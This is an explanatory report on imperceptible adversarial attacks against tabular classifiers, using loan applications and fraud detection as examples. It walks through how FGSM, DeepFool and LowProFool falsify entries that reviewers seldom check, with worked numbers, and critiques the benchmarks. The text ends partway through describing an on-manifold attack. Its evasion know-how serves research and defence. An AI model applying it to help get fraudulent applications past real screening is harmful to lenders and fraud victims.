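# Imperceptible adversarial attacks on tabular data and their link to interpretability

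## What is an adversarial example in a table of records?

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately changed so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong or undeserved answer. Most research concerns images. An early paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), described altered pictures that a network misclassified although they were indistinguishable from regular ones. But much of finance uses models that run on tables. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019) describe a customer who applies for a bank loan. The model's recommendation is to reject the application, so the customer enters false information to change the result. The false entries must also look credible to a human expert who may check the application, because an obvious lie would make the attempt fail whatever the model's output.

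In a table of records, each row is a record, such as a loan application or a card transaction, and each column is a feature, such as income or transaction amount. A classifier is a model that takes a record and returns one of a fixed set of labels, here "accept" or "reject". It typically computes a continuous score and compares it with a threshold, as *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) describes for spam and malware filters. Records whose score equals the threshold form the decision boundary, and an attacker wants to move a record across it.

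A small invented model will serve as an example. It uses three features that applicants report themselves: income, existing debts and years at the current address. The average applicant earns €35,000, owes €10,000 and has lived at the same address for 6 years. The model measures each feature as a distance from that average in standard deviations, which are €10,000, €5,000 and 5 years. Its score is

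score = 2 × income − 2 × debts + 1 × years at address,

and it accepts every applicant who scores above zero. An applicant with an income of €30,000, debts of €11,500 and 5 years at her address has the record x = (−0.5, 0.3, −0.2). Her score is −1.0 − 0.6 − 0.2 = −1.8, and the model rejects her. If she writes €34,000, €9,500 and 6 years instead, the score rises to exactly zero, and the slightest further change gets her the loan. The vector of her changes, r = (0.4, −0.4, 0.2), is the perturbation.

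Ballet and colleagues start from the usual definition for images, f(x + r) ≠ f(x), where f is the classifier and the size of the change r stays below a small bound ε. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) review 53 papers in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* and use a slightly different definition, in which the altered record must receive a label other than its true one. The two definitions agree if the model classified the original record correctly and the change does not alter the true label. In a table, the second condition can easily fail. Dyrmishi and colleagues mention an applicant whose employment status goes from "employed" to "unemployed". Only one entry changes, but a model that now rejects the application is probably right, because the applicant has become a worse risk. The definition also needs the word "undeserved" because an applicant who really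 earns €4,000 more has a better claim to the loan than one who only reports the higher figure and is as risky as before.

This kind of attack is called evasion. The attacker alters only the record given to the trained model, not the model itself. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data, for instance by adding false repayment histories to the bank's files so that the next version of the model makes wrong predictions. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field's first ten years, distinguishes the two by whether the attack happens at test time or training time. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues for the US standards institute NIST, also lists them as separate classes. The rest of this report concerns evasion.

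### The size of a change

Calling a change "small" requires a measure of size. The literature uses four, and each gives a different value for the perturbation r = (0.4, −0.4, 0.2).

- The l0 norm counts the features that changed: 3. (Strictly speaking it is not a norm, but the name has stuck.)
- The l1 norm adds up the changes without their signs: 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.0.
- The l2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance: √(0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04) = 0.6.
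- The l∞ norm, or max norm, is the largest single change: 0.4.

A low l0 norm means the attacker changes few entries, though possibly by a lot, while a low l∞ norm allows changes to any number of entries as long as each change is small.

### Attacks that follow the gradient

In the invented model, it is easy to see which entries to change and in which direction, but for a neural network with thousands of weights the attacker needs calculus. A classifier's loss measures how badly its output fits a given label. Whereas training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the record to raise it. The gradient of the loss with respect to the record has one entry per feature, which is the rate at which the loss grows as that feature increases slightly. When the score is linear, as in the invented model, the gradient of the score is the list of weights,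 here (2, −2, 1), and is the same for every applicant.

Work on tables started from three attacks on image classifiers.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, or **FGSM**. The method takes a single step, moving every feature by the same amount ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient: r = ε × sign(gradient of the loss). For a linear score, this is the most damaging change possible when the max norm of the change is limited to ε.

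**PGD**, projected gradient descent, repeats that step at a smaller size. If a step takes the record outside the allowed set, PGD moves it to the nearest point in the set. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from many random points and found that it kept reaching similar loss values. They conjectured that no attack based on gradients alone would do much better.

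**DeepFool**, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), looks for the smallest l2 change that reverses the decision. For a linear score, this change is r = −(score ÷ squared l2 norm of the weights) × weights. For other models, the algorithm approximates the score as linear near the current point, moves to the boundary estimated from that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. It adds a final overshoot of 2% to cross the boundary.

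The applicant's perturbation in the example is the DeepFool solution, which is (2, −2, 1) multiplied by 1.8 ÷ 9 = 0.2. FGSM would bring her to the same boundary with ε = 0.36, since each unit of ε adds 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 to the score. She could also inflate only her income and leave the other two entries unchanged.

| Route to the boundary | Income | Debts | Years at address | l0 | l1 | l2 | l∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
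| FGSM | +€3,600 | −€1,800 | +1.8 | 3 | 1.08 | 0.62 | **0.36** |
| DeepFool | +€4,000 | −€2,000 | +1 | 3 | 1.00 | **0.60** | 0.40 |
| Income only | +€9,000 | 0 | 0 | **1** | **0.90** | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Each route is the smallest by at least one norm (in bold), so the choice of norm determines which lie counts as small. None of the four norms reflects which entries a reviewer would check. Ballet and colleagues designed their attack, LowProFool, to address that omission.

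The attacks also differ in what they optimise. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that reverses the decision, whereas FGSM and PGD fix the maximum size of the change and try to raise the classifier's loss as much as possible within that limit. Biggio and colleagues argue for fixing the size, because a record that only just crosses the boundary fails as soon as the operator shifts the threshold slightly. They also warn that gradient steps can lead into regions with hardly any training records, where the classifier's score is an unreliable guide to whether the attack will work. To counter this, they add a term to the objective that pulls the altered record towards known legitimate ones.

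Goodfellow and colleagues used the linear case to explain why image classifiers are so easy to fool. Under the max norm, the total effect on the score grows with the number of features, while the largest single change stays the same. If the loan model had 784 features of the same average weight, one for each pixel in a 28-by-28 picture, the step needed to gain 1.8 points would shrink from 0.36 to about 0.0014. A loan form has far fewer entries, so on this argument alone, attacking a short record requires larger changes to each entry than attacking a picture does.

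### What the attacker knows

An attacker needs the model's weights to compute a gradient. Dyrmishi and colleagues call an attack white-box when the attacker has full access to the model's architecture, weights and training data. A black-box attacker can only submit records and observe the outputs, which may be scores or just the final label. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the type of model but not its weights. Of the 61 attacks in their review, 32 are black-box, 23 white-box and 6 grey-box.

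A black-box attacker has two main options. The first is trial and error, in which the attacker submits a record, looks at the answer, adjusts the record and submits it again. The second is to train a surrogate, a model that imitates the target. In the procedure Biggio and colleagues describe, the attacker gathers records similar to those the target was trained on, labels them with the target's answers where the target gives such feedback, and trains a classifier on those labels. The attacker then uses gradients to attack this surrogate, hoping that the result also works on the original. Dyrmishi and colleagues call this transferability. Surrogates also help against decision trees, whose score changes in jumps and offers no useful gradient. *Wild Patterns* notes that an attacker can run a gradient attack on a smooth surrogate instead.

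A designer may want to know how a model performs against white-box attacks, which are the worst case. But a loan applicant rarely has access to the weights of the bank's model, and she must submit another application for each query. Dyrmishi and colleagues consider black-box attacks more common in practice.

### How tables differ from images

Every pixel in an image is a whole number from 0 to 255, and any combination of pixels is a valid picture, even if it looks odd. The columns of a table, by contrast, have different types. Age is a whole number, income is close to continuous, and employment status is one entry from a short list. Engineers usually represent such a list with one-hot encoding, a block of yes-or-no columns in which exactly one contains a 1. A gradient step can leave 0.7 in one of these columns and 0.3 in another, which does not describe any possible applicant.

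The norms also depend on the units of each column. In standard deviations, the applicant's perturbation has an l2 norm of 0.6, to which all three features contribute. In euros and years, the same perturbation is (4,000, −2,000, 1) and its l2 norm is about 4,472. Falsely claiming twenty extra years at the address instead of one would barely change this norm. A perturbation size reported in a paper on tables therefore means little without the scaling used.

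Some rules also tie columns together. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses loan data to compare attacks on financial models. In that data, the monthly instalment follows from the amount, the interest rate and the term, and nobody can have more open accounts than accounts in total. A record that breaks such a domain constraint may never reach the model, because a simple validity check can reject it first.

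An attacker can normally change every pixel in an image, but some features in a table are beyond the attacker's control. Zeng and colleagues distinguish fields that the attacker reports or influences, such as stated income or transaction details, from fields that institutions control, such as credit-bureau records, a platform's internal risk scores and account history. Only the first group are mutable features.

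The last difference is that people cannot judge a record just by looking at it. Almost anyone can see that "turtle" is the wrong label for a photograph of a whale, but nobody can tell at a glance from a row of twenty figures whether an applicant will repay. Ballet and colleagues point out that judging a record takes expert knowledge, and that an expert is likely to concentrate on the few features that matter most for the decision. Since every figure is legible, "imperceptible" has to mean something like "unlikely to arouse suspicion" rather than "invisible to the eye", and that depends on the reviewer's habits as well as on the size of the change.

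### Explanations of a single decision

Reviewers cannot see why a complex model made a particular decision, so many institutions give them an explanation with the decision. The most common kind is an attribution, which scores each feature for its part in that decision.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which scores features using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. A feature's score is the average change in the model's expected output when the feature's value becomes known, taken over all orders in which the features could become known. For a linear model with independent features, the score is the feature's weight times its distance from the average. The applicant's original record therefore gets −1.0 for income, −0.6 for debts and −0.2 for years at the address, which add up to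 her −1.8.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, which works for any classifier, in *Why Should I Trust You?* LIME samples records near the one in question, collects the model's predictions for them and fits a simple linear model to the results. Large coefficients in the linear model mark the important features. This model is also a surrogate, but it imitates the original only near that one record. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) cautions that the procedure brings its own sources of uncertainty.

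A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change to a record that would have altered the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed these explanations for people subject to automated decisions under European data-protection law. If only income may change, the rejected applicant's explanation would read: "With an income just above €39,000, you would have received the loan."

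### The public datasets

Banks seldom publish their records, so most experiments use a few public datasets, four of which recur throughout this literature. The figures for the three large ones come from Zeng and colleagues, and the feature counts refer to the raw columns, before one-hot encoding.

| Dataset | Records | Features | Share of positive cases | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 20 | 30% | Tell good from bad credit risks |
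| Lending Club | 1,340,968 | 63 | 20.0% | Predict loan default |
| IEEE-CIS | 590,540 | 392 | 3.5% | Detect fraud in online payments |
| European card fraud | 284,807 | 30 | 0.17% | Detect fraudulent card transactions |

"Positive" means a case the model has to catch, such as a bad risk, a default or a fraud. When positives are this rare, accuracy is a poor measure. A classifier that labels every transaction in the card-fraud set legitimate is right 99.83% of the time but catches no fraud. Zeng and colleagues therefore rely on PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how well a model finds the rare cases without raising too many false alarms.

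The datasets also differ in what an attack study can test on them. Lending Club has the richest rules between columns. The publishers of the card-fraud set anonymised it by blending most of the original columns into new ones, so reviewers can't judge whether an altered value looks plausible, and there are hardly any domain constraints left to break. When preparing German Credit and Lending Club for their experiments, Ballet and colleagues dropped every categorical feature without a natural order and treated whole numbers as continuous, which removed some of the obstacles that set tables apart from images.

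## How can an attack hide in features that nobody checks?

Reviewers check some entries on a form more closely than others. On a loan application, they normally learn more from the salary than from the number of pets, so they are less likely to notice a false number of pets than a false salary. If the number of pets has any effect on the model's score, an attacker can make most of the changes there. Ballet and colleagues used this idea to define a measure of how noticeable a change is, and designed an attack, LowProFool, that tries to keep that measure low.

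### The measure and the optimisation problem

Each feature j gets a weight v_j, which is high if a reviewer is likely to examine that feature and low if not. Together these reviewer weights form a vector v. The perceptibility of a perturbation r is the norm of v and r multiplied feature by feature:

perceptibility(r) = ‖v ⊙ r‖

With the l2 norm, this is √(v₁²r₁² + v₂²r₂² + …). Changing a feature with weight 0.9 by one standard deviation therefore counts as much as changing a feature with weight 0.1 by nine.

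The attacker wants the least perceptible change that works. For a record x, a classifier f and a desired label t, such as "accept", the problem is:

minimise ‖v ⊙ r‖ subject to f(x + r) = t, with every value of x + r inside the permitted range of its feature.

An optimiser cannot easily work with the condition f(x + r) = t, because the label stays the same until the record crosses the decision boundary and then jumps. LowProFool replaces the condition with the classifier's loss L for the desired label, which falls gradually as the record approaches the boundary. The attack then looks for a perturbation that makes the following sum small:

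L(x + r, t) + λ‖v ⊙ r‖

The number λ sets the balance between the two goals. The larger it is, the more the attack favours changes that a reviewer is unlikely to notice over changes that are more likely to flip the classifier's prediction.

### LowProFool step by step

1. Start with the original record and a perturbation of zero.
2. Compute the gradient of the sum with respect to r. The loss pushes each feature in the direction that favours the desired label, while the penalty pulls every changed feature back towards its original value. The pull is stronger on features with a high reviewer weight.
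3. Move r a small step against the gradient.
4. Add r to the original record and clip the result, which means setting any value outside its permitted range to the nearest permitted value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, keeping every altered record along the way.
6. Among the altered records that received the desired label, return the least perceptible one.

LowProFool uses all its steps instead of stopping as soon as the label changes, as DeepFool does, because a later record may get the same label with a less noticeable change. In the last step of the published algorithm, the formula mistakenly applies the measure to the altered record instead of to the change. Read literally, the formula would favour records with small values in the closely watched columns, whatever the applicant originally wrote. The rest of the method only makes sense if the measure applies to the change.

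The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a Python library of attacks and defences, includes LowProFool. By default, its version takes 100 steps with λ = 1.5. The step size starts at 0.2 and shrinks by 2% each time. If no altered record succeeds, the function returns the original one.

### A worked example

Suppose a model scores applicants on income, savings and years at the current address, with weights w = (0.8, 0.4, 0.4). Each feature is in units of its standard deviation, which is €10,000 for income, €5,000 for savings and 5 years for time at the address. An applicant has a score of −0.4 and needs to reach 0. The reviewer usually checks the income, sometimes the savings and hardly ever the address, so the reviewer weights are v = (0.9, 0.4, 0.1).

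Any successful change must add 0.4 to the score:

0.8r₁ + 0.4r₂ + 0.4r₃ = 0.4

The smallest change by the ordinary l2 norm follows from the formula that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use in DeepFool. It is proportional to w, and the squared length of w is 0.64 + 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.96, so

r = (0.4 ÷ 0.96) × w = (0.333, 0.167, 0.167).

Its length is 0.41. Multiplying it by v, feature by feature, gives (0.300, 0.067, 0.017). The length of this new vector is the perceptibility, 0.31, and nearly all of it comes from the false income.

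To find the least perceptible change, define s_j = v_j × r_j, the change to each feature as the reviewer experiences it. Perceptibility is then the ordinary length of s. Since r_j = s_j ÷ v_j, the condition on the score becomes

(0.8 ÷ 0.9)s₁ + (0.4 ÷ 0.4)s₂ + (0.4 ÷ 0.1)s₃ = 0.4.

This is the same problem as before, with the ratios w_j ÷ v_j = (0.889, 1, 4) in place of the weights. Their squares add up to 17.79, so the solution is s = (0.4 ÷ 17.79) × (0.889, 1, 4) = (0.020, 0.022, 0.090). Dividing by v once more turns s back into a change to the record:

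r = (0.022, 0.056, 0.899)

Each r_j is thus proportional to w_j ÷ v_j². This change has a length of 0.90, more than twice that of the ordinary solution, but its perceptibility is only 0.095. The table also includes FGSM, which needs a step of ε = 0.25 here.

| Route to the boundary | Income | Savings | Years at address | l2 length | Perceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | +€3,333 | +€833 | +0.8 | **0.41** | 0.31 |
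| FGSM | +€2,500 | +€1,250 | +1.3 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Least perceptible | +€222 | +€281 | +4.5 | 0.90 | **0.095** |

The applicant barely changes the income she reports but claims four and a half extra years at her address, and those years produce 90% of the gain in score. FGSM happens to be less perceptible than DeepFool here, although neither method accounts for the reviewer.

LowProFool leads to the same direction. Where the two parts of its gradient cancel out, the part from the loss is proportional to w_j and the part from the penalty is proportional to v_j² × r_j, so r_j is again proportional to w_j ÷ v_j². λ determines how far the attack goes in that direction. With the usual logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−score)), and λ = 1.5, the sum of loss and penalty is smallest at a score of about +0.59, well past the boundary. If λ is above 2.1, the sum is smallest at a negative score, so the search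 settles on a record the model still rejects. Choosing among all the successful records at the end corrects some of the overshoot when λ is low, but it cannot help if no record crosses the boundary.

### The gap between model and reviewer

In the linear case, the perceptibility of the best attack is the missing score divided by the length of the vector of ratios w_j ÷ v_j, which is 0.4 ÷ 4.22 in the example. A single large ratio is enough to make the attack hard to notice, and the ratio for years at the address is 4. The attack therefore exploits features that the model weights heavily but the reviewer barely checks. If the reviewer gave all features equal weight, the least perceptible change would be the one DeepFool finds.

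One of two obvious remedies in the example is to stop applicants from changing the neglected entry. If the bank takes the years at the address from an official register, only income and savings remain mutable, and the perceptibility of the best attack rises from 0.095 to 0.30.

The other remedy is for the reviewer to divide the same total attention differently among the features. Suppose the squares of the reviewer weights must still add up to 0.98, as they do for (0.9, 0.4, 0.1). The best choice makes the squares proportional to the model's weights, which gives v = (0.70, 0.49, 0.49) and raises the perceptibility of the best attack to 0.25. No other division does better, because the attacker can always change every feature by 0.25, and the perceptibility of that change is 0.25 × √0.98 ≈ 0.25 for every such v. To choose these weights, the reviewer has to know which features the model relies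 on. Renard, Laugel and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Potential Local Adversarial Examples for Human-Interpretable Defense*, had already proposed showing a human expert the features critical to the decision at hand.

The measure fails when a feature has a weight of zero. If the reviewer never checked the time at the address, the applicant could reach the boundary by adding five years to it alone, with a perceptibility of exactly zero. Adding fifty years would also give zero, and only the clipping would limit how many years the applicant could add. The measure also treats each feature separately, so it does not account for impossible combinations, such as a 22-year-old who has lived at one address for 30 years.

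### The experiment on credit data

Ballet and colleagues tested LowProFool on neural networks trained on four credit datasets, including German Credit, Lending Club and Australian Credit. They attacked 250 test records from each dataset and compared the results with those of DeepFool and FGSM. For the reviewer weights, they used the absolute Pearson correlation between each feature and the label, which measures the strength of their linear relationship from 0 to 1.

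"Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data" reports that LowProFool reversed a high share of decisions with changes that were imperceptible by the paper's own measure. In the comparison, results on the Australian Credit dataset departed from the general pattern.

A low perceptibility score is weak evidence that LowProFool is the better search method, because LowProFool is the only one of the three attacks designed to minimise that score. In the worked example, even a perfect version of DeepFool has a perceptibility score three times as high as LowProFool's. A fairer comparison would use the same substitution as that example to multiply every column by its reviewer weight, run DeepFool on the rescaled record and convert the result back. This version of DeepFool would minimise the same measure as LowProFool, so any remaining difference would come from the search. *TabAttackBench* (2025),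 a benchmark of attacks on tables, describes LowProFool as an updated DeepFool with a weighted norm, although the two search in different ways.

FGSM is a weak baseline. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had shown on image classifiers that its single step is a coarse approximation and that DeepFool typically needs changes about five times smaller. On some datasets, FGSM left some images correctly classified even with a very large step. Beating it is therefore little evidence of how LowProFool compares with stronger attacks such as PGD, published two years earlier. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) compared five attacks by several other criteria and found LowProFool the least imperceptible of the three that do not fix a maximum size for the change in advance.

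The published formula for the weights contains another slip. Ballet and colleagues describe v as a unit vector, but they divide the correlations by the vector's squared length instead of its length. This multiplies all perceptibility scores on a dataset by the same factor, so it does not affect the ranking of attacks on that dataset, but scores from different datasets are not on a common scale.

The setting also favoured the attacker, who had white-box access. Ballet and colleagues dropped all categorical features without a natural order, such as the purpose of the loan, so the attack never had to handle them. This simplifies the task considerably for German Credit, where 13 of the 20 features are categorical.

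### Where the reviewer weights come from

The most important limitation is that no reviewer took part. A feature's correlation with the label shows how well it predicts the outcome by itself, which may not be why a person checks it. Reviewers may prefer to check entries they can verify against a payslip, or entries where they have seen fraud before. They may also check different things for a student than for a pensioner, whereas LowProFool uses the same weights for every record.

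Correlation can also miss patterns that an experienced reviewer knows. If both the youngest and the oldest applicants often default, the correlation between age and default may be close to zero. LowProFool would then treat age as a feature that nobody checks, although a reviewer might check it first.

The networks learned from the same labels that Ballet and colleagues used to compute the correlations, yet an attacker could reverse many of the networks' decisions while mostly avoiding the features with the highest correlations. The networks must therefore respond to features that have only a weak straight-line relationship with the outcome. The experiment does not show whether loan officers neglect these same features, because that would require data on loan officers. Anyone who has such data can already use it, as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox accepts any vector of weights in place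 of the correlations.

Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, came closer to describing a reviewer's work. This team at Sony studied fraud detection, where a person may inspect risky transactions before they go through. Their norm keeps apart what reviewers check and what the model uses. For each feature, h is 1 if reviewers check it and 0 if they do not, and m is its importance to the model. The norm then multiplies the change to that feature by

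αh + β[(1 − h)(1 − m) + hm],

where α and β are constants between 0 and 1. If both are 0.5, a checked feature with importance 0.9 gets a weight of 0.95, and an unchecked feature of the same importance gets only 0.05. The search therefore heads straight for features that matter to the model and that reviewers ignore. An unchecked feature with importance 0.1 gets 0.45, though, and a reviewer would be no more likely to notice a change there. So the norm partly measures how wasteful a change is, as well as how noticeable.

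The researchers tested the norm on German Credit with XGBoost, a tree ensemble, treating rejected applications as the frauds. They assumed that reviewers would check 10 of the 20 features, including the loan's purpose and amount. They then ran three black-box attacks (Boundary, HopSkipJump and ZOO) on the 82 risky applications in the test set that the model had classified correctly.

At first, none of the attacks succeeded. The library's versions of the attacks treated any risk score below 0.5 as acceptance, but this model rejected every application with a score above 0.192. With the correct threshold, all three attacks succeeded every time. The researchers also made the attacks produce valid values for each column. The table shows how many checked fields the attacks changed in total after both fixes.

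| Attack | Ordinary norm | Norm with checked fields | The same, with four features locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 592 | 214 | 228 |
| HopSkipJump | 554 | 465 | 418 |
| ZOO | 159 | 133 | 153 |

The locked features are those the researchers assumed an applicant cannot alter, such as age and credit history. For the Boundary attack, the new norm reduced the changes to checked fields by 64%, from about seven per application to fewer than three. For the other two attacks, the reduction was only 16%. ZOO with the ordinary norm changed fewer checked fields than Boundary with the new norm, so the choice of attack mattered at least as much as the choice of norm.

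Cartella and colleagues also assumed what a reviewer would check. They chose the ten checked features themselves and did not show any altered application to a loan officer. They call one of their examples highly imperceptible because it changes a single field, the status of the applicant's checking account. In the dataset's coding, the entry changes from a balance below 200 marks to no checking account. The risk score drops from 0.275 to 0.127, and the model accepts the application. But a loan officer could easily ask about that field, and a bank can look up whether the applicant has an account there.

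The same team also attacked a fraud detection system in commercial use, about which they disclose few details. They trained a surrogate model, used it to alter 44 fraudulent transactions and submitted these to the real system. It gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the original transaction and automatically accepted 6 (13.6%). Though the sample is small, this is the best evidence in this group of studies that such attacks can work outside the laboratory. It doesn't show that the changes would escape a reviewer, because accepted transactions skipped the human check.

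*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) argues against requiring attacks on tabular data to be imperceptible. According to the paper, imperceptibility is poorly defined for tables and sometimes irrelevant, and requiring it leads researchers to ignore attacks that a person could notice but that still work. The requirement also ignores the attacker's profit, which can differ greatly between successful attacks. The objection is convincing for systems that send only suspicious cases to a person. If a fraudster's changes bring the risk score below the threshold, nobody reviews the case, so those changes can include even the field that reviewers watch most closely.

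## How can one measure whether a change would be noticed?

LowProFool weights each feature by how closely a reviewer looks at it, but Ballet and colleagues had to guess those weights. Most other measures use only the table to calculate how far a record moved, how many of its entries changed, or how well the result fits in with the other records. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* defines seven properties of imperceptible attacks. Four have formulas, and the other three require someone to read the altered record and judge it.

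### Seven properties of a change

The table applies them to the rejected applicant from the first example, who added €4,000 to her income, took €2,000 off her debts and claimed one more year at her address. Her perturbation, in standard deviations, is r = (0.4, −0.4, 0.2).

| Property | Formula or test | Credit example |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | l1, l2 or l∞ norm of r | The l2 norm is 0.6 |
| Sparsity | Number of features with r_j ≠ 0 | 3 of 3 entries changed |
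| Deviation | √(r V⁻¹ rᵀ), where V is the covariance matrix of the data | 0.82, if income and debts have a correlation of 0.5 and years at the address are independent of both |
| Sensitivity | Absolute size of r_j ÷ standard deviation of feature j, added up over the numerical features | 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.0 |
| Immutability | Do fixed attributes stay the same? | Fails if she also changes her age |
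| Feasibility | Is each value possible by itself? | Fails if she claims 140 years at her address |
| Feature interdependency | Do related values still fit together? | Fails if she reports a salary but remains "unemployed" |

Deviation is the Mahalanobis distance, a version of the l2 norm that accounts for correlations between features. If people with higher incomes tend to owe more, raising both figures is less unusual than raising one and lowering the other. If the applicant had added €2,000 to her debts instead of subtracting it, her deviation would be 0.50 rather than 0.82, with the same l2 norm.

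A weakness of the formula is that it measures distance from the original record, not from the centre of the data. The applicant's true record has a Mahalanobis distance of 0.83 from the average applicant, while her altered record has a distance of only 0.12. The formula still gives her a deviation of 0.82, even though her lies make her look more ordinary.

Sensitivity gives more weight to changes in features that vary little. If the number of children has a standard deviation of 0.5, falsely reporting two extra children adds 4 to the sum, ten times as much as reporting an extra €4,000 of income. When the columns are already measured in standard deviations, as here, sensitivity is the l1 norm of the change.

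Immutability mixes the question of whether a feature should be changed with the question of whether a change would be noticed. The study treats sex and race as immutable partly for ethical reasons, but those reasons would not stop an attacker. Whether a bank would notice a false marital status depends on whether it checks that entry against a document.

### How five attacks scored

The study ran FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, LowProFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W) on three models and five datasets, including German Credit. C&W minimises the size of the change plus a term that falls to zero once the label flips. LowProFool could be run only on the two datasets without categorical features, both medical. The table shows the results for a neural network on one of them, Diabetes, which has eight features.

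| Attack | Success rate | Features changed | l2 norm | Deviation | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.7% | 7.5 | 0.79 | 0.146 | 1.75 |
| PGD | 72.7% | 7.6 | 0.80 | 0.149 | 1.77 |
| LowProFool | 72.7% | 7.6 | 0.60 | 0.113 | 1.19 |
| DeepFool | 72.7% | 7.5 | 0.29 | 0.056 | 0.57 |
| C&W | 71.9% | 8.0 | **0.21** | **0.034** | **0.36** |

All five attacks changed nearly every feature, just as image attacks change nearly every pixel. On the other three measures, C&W did best, followed by DeepFool. But none of the measures uses reviewer weights, so this comparison puts LowProFool at a disadvantage, as the original experiment put DeepFool at one.

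The settings may also have worsened LowProFool's results. The study used λ = 0.5, a third of the default in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. In the earlier example of the applicant who claimed extra years at her address, this would move the minimum of LowProFool's sum from a score of +0.59 to +2.0, much further past the boundary. Such an overshoot might explain the results for two patients in the study, whom LowProFool raised to the same glucose level of 199 and body mass index of 67.1. The identical values suggest that the search hit its clipping limits. For one of these patients, C&W reversed the prediction by raising glucose from 74 to about 137 and body mass index from 29.7 to about 46.

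DeepFool did worst on immutability. Against a neural network trained on Adult, a set of census records, it changed the person's race in 10% of cases and marital status in 17%. FGSM and PGD never changed either, but only because of the encoding. They could move each column by at most 0.3, so the original category stayed at 0.7 or more, the others stayed at 0.3 or less, and rounding restored the original values. On COMPAS, a dataset about the risk that defendants will reoffend, DeepFool changed one man's age from 80 to 18 but left him in the age group "Greater than 45", a contradiction that a clerk could spot without knowing anything about the model.

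The study concludes that there is a trade-off between success and imperceptibility. The results for the C&W attack partly support this. It made the smallest changes in most comparisons but reversed far fewer decisions on some models, with success rates between 5% and 26% on the linear support vector classifier. Successful records had also moved further than unsuccessful ones, but this may have a simpler explanation. The highest success rates are close to each model's accuracy. For logistic regression on German Credit, for example, the highest success rate is 81.3% and the accuracy is 80.5%. This suggests that the attacks reversed nearly every decision, but that a reversal counted as a failure if it corrected a decision the model had originally got wrong. Records that a model gets wrong often lie near the decision boundary, where a small change is enough to reverse the decision, which may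 be why the unsuccessful records moved less.

### A larger benchmark

*TabAttackBench*, by largely the same group, extends the comparison to 11 datasets and four models: logistic regression, a standard neural network and two transformers for tables. It tests FGSM, BIM, PGD, DeepFool and C&W, with random noise as a baseline. BIM works like PGD without the random start. The paper describes LowProFool but doesn't test it, so the Diabetes and Breast Cancer results from the earlier study remain the group's only measurements of that attack. The benchmark also has no tree ensembles or credit data.

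Its main addition is the outlier rate, which is the share of altered records whose deviation exceeds a statistical cut-off. The ranges below cover the four models.

| Dataset | FGSM, BIM and PGD | DeepFool | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | about 100% | 20–46% | 14–34% |
| COMPAS | 100% | 22–51% | 6–9% |
| Electricity | 60–88% | 12–39% | 2–9% |

The high rates in the first column are partly due to the size of the permitted change. The benchmark scales every numerical column to run from 0 to 1 and lets these three attacks change each value by up to 0.3. If incomes ranged from zero to €200,000, an attack could change one by up to €60,000. The printed formula also measures distance from the original record, although the accompanying text describes distance from the centre of the distribution. If the formula is applied as printed, the outlier rate counts large changes, whether or not the altered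 records look strange.

Some of C&W's values are also low because the attack left the data unchanged. Against logistic regression on one dataset, it changed no features, so its l2 distance was zero. Including failed attempts in the averages therefore makes weak attacks seem less perceptible.

The benchmark combines the four measures into an imperceptibility score, where lower is better. It takes the logarithm of one plus each value, then the harmonic mean of the results. This is meant to make a deficiency in any one measure show up in the score, but a harmonic mean is pulled towards its smallest value, and here small values are good. Suppose an attack changes every feature, always produces outliers and has an l2 distance of 1, but has a sensitivity of only 0.01. Its score is about 0.04 with the ordinary harmonic mean, or 0.15 with the printed formula, which is four times as large. Both are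 below the benchmark's threshold of 0.181, the lowest score of random noise, so the attack counts as imperceptible.

In the benchmark, most of DeepFool's results count as both effective and imperceptible by this score and the success rate. Those of FGSM, BIM and PGD count as effective but perceptible, while C&W's split into a group that succeeds and another that mostly fails. DeepFool and C&W also make smaller changes than the other three attacks on the separate measures, but the score adds little to those measures.

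### Attacks that produce typical records

An attacker could also search only among records that look typical. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) does this with a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained on ordinary records. The encoder compresses a record into a short list of numbers, its latent vector, and the decoder turns that vector back into a record. Training penalises reconstruction errors and keeps the latent vectors close to a standard bell-shaped distribution, so that nearby vectors decode to similar, plausible records. A third term in the training loss keeps the classes apart.

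The attack then takes place in the latent space:

1. Encode the record as z and start with a latent change δ of zero.
2. Decode z + δ and submit the resulting record to the target classifier.
3. Compute how far the classifier's score for the true label exceeds its highest score for any other label.
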